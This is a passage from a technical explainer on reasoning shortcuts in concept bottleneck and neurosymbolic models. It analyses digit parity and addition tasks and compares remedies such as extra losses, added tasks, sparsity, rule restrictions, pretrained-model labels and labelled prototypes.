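Developers would prefer to prevent collapse with an extra loss term that uses only the images. Bortolotti and colleagues tested three such terms on the bottleneck model, separately and together. None improved the concept or rule scores on parity. Only contrastive learning had a clear benefit, which was to reduce collapse.

Entropy maximization encourages a model to use all its concept values equally often. With $k$ concepts, the penalty is

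$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H[p(c_i)]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a concept's values over the data, scaled so that equal use gives 1. A parity extractor has a scaled entropy of $\ln 2 / \ln 10 \approx 0.30$, so its penalty is 0.70, while a perfect digit classifier has a penalty of 0.

Like the classifier, an extractor reaches 0 if it spreads its probability equally over the five odd values for every odd digit and over the five even values for every even digit. Such an extractor can still fit every parity label. The penalty depends on how often the model uses each value, not on which images receive it.

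The entropy term probably helped on addition because the sums already favour the right assignment of digits to values, so spreading the values out can move training away from a poor solution. On parity, the labels don't distinguish the odd digits from each other, or the even ones.

A reconstruction penalty is guaranteed to prevent a model from merging concepts only if the model keeps concepts separate from style. The loss doesn't stop the model from storing a digit's identity in the style variables, which the decoder also receives. The model can then reconstruct a 7 correctly even though its concept layer encodes only that the digit is odd. On Clevr, the published encoder has 640 style variables and 40 concept outputs, so the style variables have ample capacity to store concept information.

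The parity experiment may also have been too weak a test of reconstruction. The researchers gave the reconstruction penalty a weight of 0.01, although the smallest weight in the search they describe was 0.1. A larger weight might have reduced collapse, even if the model could still use the style variables to avoid the penalty.

For contrastive learning, the researchers made a second version of each image by cropping, resizing and blurring it and changing its colours. The loss is lower when the model's concept predictions are similar for the two versions and different from those for other images in the batch. A model that uses a single value for all odd digits has a higher loss because it cannot distinguish a 3 from a 7, so training encourages it to use more values.

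However, the loss treats any two different images as a pair to separate, whether they show a 3 and a 7 or two 7s by different writers. The model can therefore divide the odd digits by stroke thickness or another feature that survives the changes, which would reduce collapse without producing the right concepts.

Some image changes can work against the intended concepts. On Clevr, the researchers applied the same colour changes as on the digits. This trains the model to make similar concept predictions for an object after its colour shifts, although colour is one of the four concepts it should learn.

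## Extra tasks, sparse rules and other prior assumptions

One extra label per image pair can remove every joint shortcut from the four-digit parity task. In this task, the digits run from 0 to 3, all 16 pairs occur in training, and one shared extractor reads both images. With parity labels alone, the task has 110,592 joint shortcuts, all of which merge digits. The extra label could be 1 if the first digit is at least 2 and 0 otherwise.

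The parity label keeps even digits apart from odd ones, so the model could only merge 0 with 2, or 1 with 3. If 0 and 2 shared a value, the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 1) would lead to the same cell of the learned table. Both sums are odd, but the second label is 0 for one pair and 1 for the other, so no entry fits both. The same argument rules out merging 1 with 3. The extractor can therefore only rename the digits. There are 24 ways to do so and two orders in which to store the results, for a total of 48 optimal solutions. All 48 have the intended semantics, so there are no joint shortcuts.

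Neither label is enough without the other. A model trained only on the second label could merge 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.

If a person supplies both rules, the number of shortcuts falls from 63 to one. The remaining shortcut is an extractor that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, which preserves both labels. It counts as a shortcut only because the standard for given rules doesn't allow renaming.

### Separate extractors for the two images

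This result relies on the shared extractor because the second label depends only on the first digit. If each image has its own extractor, the second extractor can still merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. The table gives the number of joint shortcuts for several versions of the task, ignoring table cells that no image reaches.

| Labels | Shared extractor | Separate extractors |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 120 | 12,960 |
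| Parity, and whether the first digit is at least 2 | 0 | 2,880 |
| Parity, and whether the sum is at least 3 | 0 | 0 |

The full count, which includes the unused cells, is misleading here. With separate extractors, adding the second label raises it from 4,497,408 to 38,338,560, because each unused cell can now hold any of four label combinations instead of two.

The label in the last row works for both images because it depends on both digits. For example, 0 + 1 is less than 3, while 2 + 1 is exactly 3. This label would be enough even without the parity label.

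The choice of task matters more with ten digits. A yes-or-no label about the first digit alone can at most split each group of digits in two, so separating the five odd digits from one another takes at least three such labels. But the earlier label for whether the sum is at least 10 separates all ten digits by itself.

Extra labels on the same images do not make up for missing combinations. If the four (even, odd) pairs are absent from training, the two labels still force the extractor to keep all digits distinct. But four cells of the table are never trained, and each can hold any of four label combinations. That leaves $48 \times (4^4 - 1) = 12{,}240$ joint shortcuts, in all of which the concepts are correct but the rule is wrong.

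### Many tasks without separate processing

Bortolotti and colleagues describe the effect of an added task as a further condition on the optimal solutions. Let $\mathcal{G}_\tau$ be the set of training concept vectors that also have a label for task $\tau$, let $\beta_\tau$ be the part of the learned inference layer that predicts this label, and let $\beta_\tau^*$ be the true rule for it. The counting formula then includes the factor

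$$\mathbb{1}\big\{\beta_\tau(\alpha(g)) = \beta_\tau^*(g) \text{ for every } g \in \mathcal{G}_\tau\big\}$$

A pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ is optimal only if it also meets this condition. The same extractor $\alpha$ must work for all the tasks, so each task can rule out some extractors that the others allow.

However, the condition cannot exclude a code that merely scrambles the concept vectors. Take any one-to-one map $\varphi$ from true concept vectors to learned ones, and let the inference layer undo it before applying the true rule:

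$$\alpha = \varphi, \qquad \beta_\tau = \beta_\tau^* \circ \varphi^{-1}$$

This fits every label of every task, however many tasks there are. The earlier code that replaces the first digit with the last digit of the sum is one example.

With enough tasks and full coverage, the number of optimal extractors falls to $|\mathcal{G}|!$, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of concept vectors. For two digits from 0 to 3 this is $16! \approx 2.1 \times 10^{13}$, of which only 1,152 are permitted renamings. Adding tasks can stop a model from merging concept vectors, but preventing it from mixing the concepts requires something else, such as separate processing.

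The evidence for added tasks is mostly theoretical. Bortolotti and colleagues write that they evaluated all the strategies they discuss, but they report no results for a model with added tasks. They also warn that it may be hard to collect enough different tasks that use the same concepts.

### Sparsity across tasks

A preference for sparse rules can exclude some of the scrambled codes. In this context, a rule is sparse if it uses few of the available concepts. In the earlier example of an object that may be red and may be round, the mixed code keeps "red" but replaces "round" with "exactly one of the two holds". The two codes differ in the number of concepts needed for each label:

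| Labels to predict | Concepts used, intended code | Concepts used, mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Red; round | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Red; exactly one of the two | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| All three | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |

In the first row, a penalty on the number of concepts used favours the intended code. Of the 24 one-to-one codes, it leaves only the eight permitted renamings, so no joint shortcut remains. In the second row, the same penalty favours a wrong code. In the last row, all 24 codes receive the same penalty, so it has no effect. Sparsity therefore identifies the concepts only if the tasks depend on few of the true concepts, and in sufficiently different ways.

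*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) gives a theorem based on this idea for many tasks that share one learned representation. Each task has its own predictor, which is penalized for using many features. Under the theorem's conditions, this encourages a representation with one feature per underlying factor. The predictors are learned, so the result applies when the rules are not given. The paper also turns the idea into a training method, which recovered such representations on regression tasks made from the 3D Shapes images.

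*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* studies continuous factors and linear predictors. Suppose one task is to predict an object's size $z_1$ and another its brightness $z_2$. A representation that stores $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ loses no information, but each prediction needs two features instead of one, so the penalty rises. With discrete concepts and a learned table, the model can encode the concepts in many more ways than these linear mixtures. The paper's conclusion leaves nonlinear predictors to future work, so its theorem does not cover a parity table.

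*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, may be a closer match. Bortolotti and colleagues cite its Theorem 2 as proof that a variant of the bottleneck model, trained with labels and a sparsity penalty, recovers concepts with the intended semantics and so avoids joint shortcuts. The paper looks for directions in a language model's internal activations that must change if the model is to behave differently, which is quite a different application from reading digits. Its abstract calls the method unsupervised, while Bortolotti and colleagues mention label supervision. Presumably the labels describe the model's behaviour rather than the concepts.

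In the parity task, a model can still merge 3 with 7 under a sparsity penalty, so the theorem cannot mean that such a penalty is sufficient for every task. The parity of a sum depends on both digits, so a rule over the true digits uses two concepts, as does a rule over the digits' parities. A penalty on the number of concepts used is therefore the same for both rules.

A penalty on the number of weights would favour the joint shortcut. Suppose the inference layer predicts "even" by default and needs one nonzero weight for each pair of values that should give "odd". It needs 50 such weights with ten distinct digits, but only two with the parity extractor, for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

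Self-explaining neural networks normally include a sparsity term, but Bortolotti and colleagues left it out of their version because it conflicts with the concept quality they wanted to study.

### Restricting the form of the rule

A learned table can hold any value in the cells that training does not cover. A rule with a fixed form and few parameters is more constrained, and can extend correctly to combinations absent from the training data.

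Digit addition is a good example. Suppose the concept values are the numbers 0 to 9, a shared extractor assigns them, and the model must predict the sum exactly with a linear rule:

$$y = u\,c_1 + v\,c_2 + w$$

Eleven training pairs then determine the answers for all 100. Ten of them are (0, 0), (1, 0) and so on up to (9, 0). Each step raises the sum by 1, so it must change the learned value of the first digit by the same amount, $1/u$. Only the ten values from 0 to 9 are available, so the steps must all be +1 or all be −1. The extractor therefore either reads each digit correctly or replaces $d$ with $9 - d$. The eleventh pair, (0, 1), forces $v$ to equal $u$, and this also determines $w$. Both extractors have the intended semantics, and the model gets every other sum right. With an unrestricted table, leaving out just the pair (4, 7) allows more than 130 million joint shortcuts.

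The linear rule works because addition is linear. It cannot represent parity over digit values. The linear layer of a bottleneck model is somewhat more flexible than the formula above, since it has a separate weight for each value of each digit, but this doesn't help. Let $s(c_1, c_2)$ be the layer's score for "odd" minus its score for "even". Each digit contributes its own amount to $s$, so for any such layer

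$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

Correct labels require both terms on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore replaced the linear layer with a second-degree one, which has a weight for each pair of digit values.

They made the same change for addition, again on the grounds that a linear layer is not expressive enough. In principle, though, a linear layer can represent addition. If the score for each possible sum $y$ is $K\big(y(c_1 + c_2) - y^2/2\big)$, the correct sum always scores highest, and each digit contributes to the score separately. For the digits 7 and 2, the score is $40.5K$ for the sum 9 and $40K$ for 8 and 10. The researchers may still have had good practical reasons for the change, since such a layer needs large weights to make confident predictions.

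A rule of the wrong form can also fit the training data perfectly. If the (even, odd) pairs are missing from the parity task, a linear layer no longer faces a contradiction. Rearranging the equation gives its score for the missing pair (0, 1):

$$s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1) - s(1,0)$$

The first two terms are negative, and the last subtracts a positive number, so the layer must label (0, 1) as even, which is wrong. The same argument applies to all 25 missing pairs, whatever concepts the extractor learns, as long as it processes the images separately. So here the restriction does determine the answers for unseen combinations, and all of them are wrong. The trained bottleneck model that got nearly every missing pair wrong had a second-degree layer, so this argument doesn't explain its errors.

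Symmetry would be a better restriction for this task. It requires that swapping the two concept values does not change the label. With a shared extractor, a missing pair such as (4, 7) must then get the same label as (7, 4), which is in the training data. For four digits, this removes all 720 joint shortcuts that have correct concepts but a wrong rule. Models can still merge digits, but those that do now label the missing pairs correctly.

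Symmetry would be a poor assumption for subtraction or for a label that depends only on the first digit. If training covers every pair, the model cannot fit the data, so the developer will notice the mistake. If some pairs are missing, the training loss may not reveal it, as with the linear layer. Restricting the rule therefore relies on knowledge of the task that the training data may not confirm.

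### Rules that contain the concept labels

Some rules supply much more information about the concepts than they appear to. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode given rules as matrices through which gradients can flow. One of their test tasks is MNIST-Half, where the training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If the model knows only that it should add the digits, three readings fit:

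| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Takemura and Inoue report that their method reduces such shortcuts, and they credit the direct link between each network output and one logical statement. But the constraints in their worked example go beyond defining addition. One requires the network to read the images as a 2 and a 3 if the label is 5. In this data set the label 5 always comes from those two digits, so the constraint amounts to a label for each image, and the other three constraints do the same for the remaining sums. Unless the other systems received equivalent constraints, the improvement may come partly from this extra information.

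A weaker assumption, requiring five distinct values, would have been enough to identify the digits, because both wrong readings give two different digits the same value.

A person must write the rules for Takemura and Inoue's method, which does not learn them. If a model also had to learn the constraints, it would have no way to determine that a 5 should come from a 2 and a 3.

### Concept labels from pretrained models

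Large pretrained models that process text and images can label concepts cheaply, and several recent bottleneck models use them in place of human annotators. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest such labels for future work but did not use them in their experiments. They urge caution, citing *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). They worry that wrong labels could pass on the pretrained model's biases and cause joint shortcuts instead of preventing them.

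Whether training exposes such errors depends on the task. Suppose the labelling model labels every 3 as a 7. On the addition task, an extractor trained on these labels cannot fit the sums, so the error shows up in the loss. On the parity task, the model fits both the concept labels and the task labels, because 3 and 7 are both odd, and so learns a joint shortcut. If the labelling model instead labelled every 3 as an 8, the parity task would also expose the error.

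This limitation is awkward because wrong concept labels are hardest to detect on the tasks that most need labels. Addition has no joint shortcuts when the digits are processed separately, so it doesn't need them. If the labelling model swaps 3 and 7 everywhere, no learned table will conflict with its labels on any task. The concepts would then be correct up to renaming, but their names would mislead anyone who trusted them.

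*Measuring What Matters* provides some evidence on automatic concept values from a synthetic decision task about robots. The paper's bottleneck models have learned inference layers. After training, the researchers corrected the concepts a model was uncertain about, using different sources for the corrections. The table shows an ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy on two versions of the task.

| Source of corrections | First version | Second version |
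|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Always correct | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| Expert | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Language model | 83.6% | 80.3% |

The language model's answers helped in one version and slightly hurt in the other. Across the benchmark, corrections could also lower accuracy when the list of concepts was generated automatically. These experiments changed concept values during prediction, so they do not show what would happen if the same answers were used as training labels, but they are a reason to test the labels on a sample that people have checked.

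### Labelled prototypes

A handful of reliable labels can have a large effect if the model uses them well. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, combine a given rule with a prototype for each concept value. A network turns every image into a vector, and the prototype for the digit 7 is the average vector of the labelled sevens. For a new image with vector $z$, the probability of the value $c$ depends on the distance to its prototype $m_c$:

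$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

If an image's squared distance is 1 to the prototype for 7 and 3 to the prototype for 3, and all other prototypes are far away, the image is a 7 with probability 0.88.

The distances also affect how the model learns from unlabelled images. When a prediction violates the rule, the correction to the image's vector gives more weight to nearby prototypes, whereas a standard network adjusts its outputs without regard to what the image resembles. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's example, the vector for a picture of a dog lies near the dog prototype. The size of the error signal is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.0005 for "shark", compared with about 1.0 for each in a standard network.

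The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks. MNIST-EvenOdd is digit addition in which each training pair has two even digits or two odd ones, Kand-Logic uses patterns of coloured shapes, and BDD-OIA is the driving task. The table gives concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog. For the third column, the researchers pretrained an ordinary network on the labelled images, adding more than 150 altered copies on the first two benchmarks.

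| Benchmark | No concept labels | Pretraining on labelled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, one labelled image per digit | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic, one labelled image per class | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA, 126 labelled frames | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The digit result is impressive for ten labelled images. On Kand-Logic, pretraining was nearly as good. The driving result is weak evidence because the scores varied by about 0.15 between runs and even the best was poor. The method also needs examples of nearly every value. On Kand-Logic, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one class had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

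Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that one labelled image per value can rule out as many deterministic shortcuts as labelling every image of that value. The proof assumes separability, meaning that all images of a given digit lie closest to the same prototype and different digits lie closest to different prototypes. This assumption rules out merging digits, though a prototype may still have the wrong name. In the four-digit parity task with full coverage, all 110,592 joint shortcuts merge digits, so the assumption would remove them without any concept labels. Labels would be needed only to name the clusters.

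Training on parity does not guarantee separability. The network could give all odd digits the same vector, so the prototypes for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would coincide. Every odd digit would then get a probability of 1/5 for each odd value, which still fits every parity label. The method includes a loss for classifying labelled images that were not used to compute the prototype. With only one labelled image per digit and no altered copies, no image is left for this loss, and the collapsed solution is optimal.

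*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* avoids this gap by always training the network to classify altered copies of the labelled image. For each training example, the method lists concept vectors that the rule allows, such as (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, 7) for the sum 10, and favours those that best match the prototypes. It reached 96% digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searches such lists without prototypes. On 4×4 Sudoku boards labelled only as valid or invalid, it reached 99% accuracy, compared with 32% for the earlier method.

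Both prototype methods were given the rule, so their results do not carry over directly to joint shortcuts. The method that searches lists of candidates could not start without a rule, because the rule determines which concept vectors go on the list for a sum of 10. The method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia could in principle train a learned table alongside the prototypes, but correct digits would not be enough on MNIST-EvenOdd. Its training pairs contain only digits of equal parity, which make up 50 of the 100 possible pairs, so at least half of the table would receive no training. Those entries could hold any sum, whereas a given addition rule would still produce the correct one.
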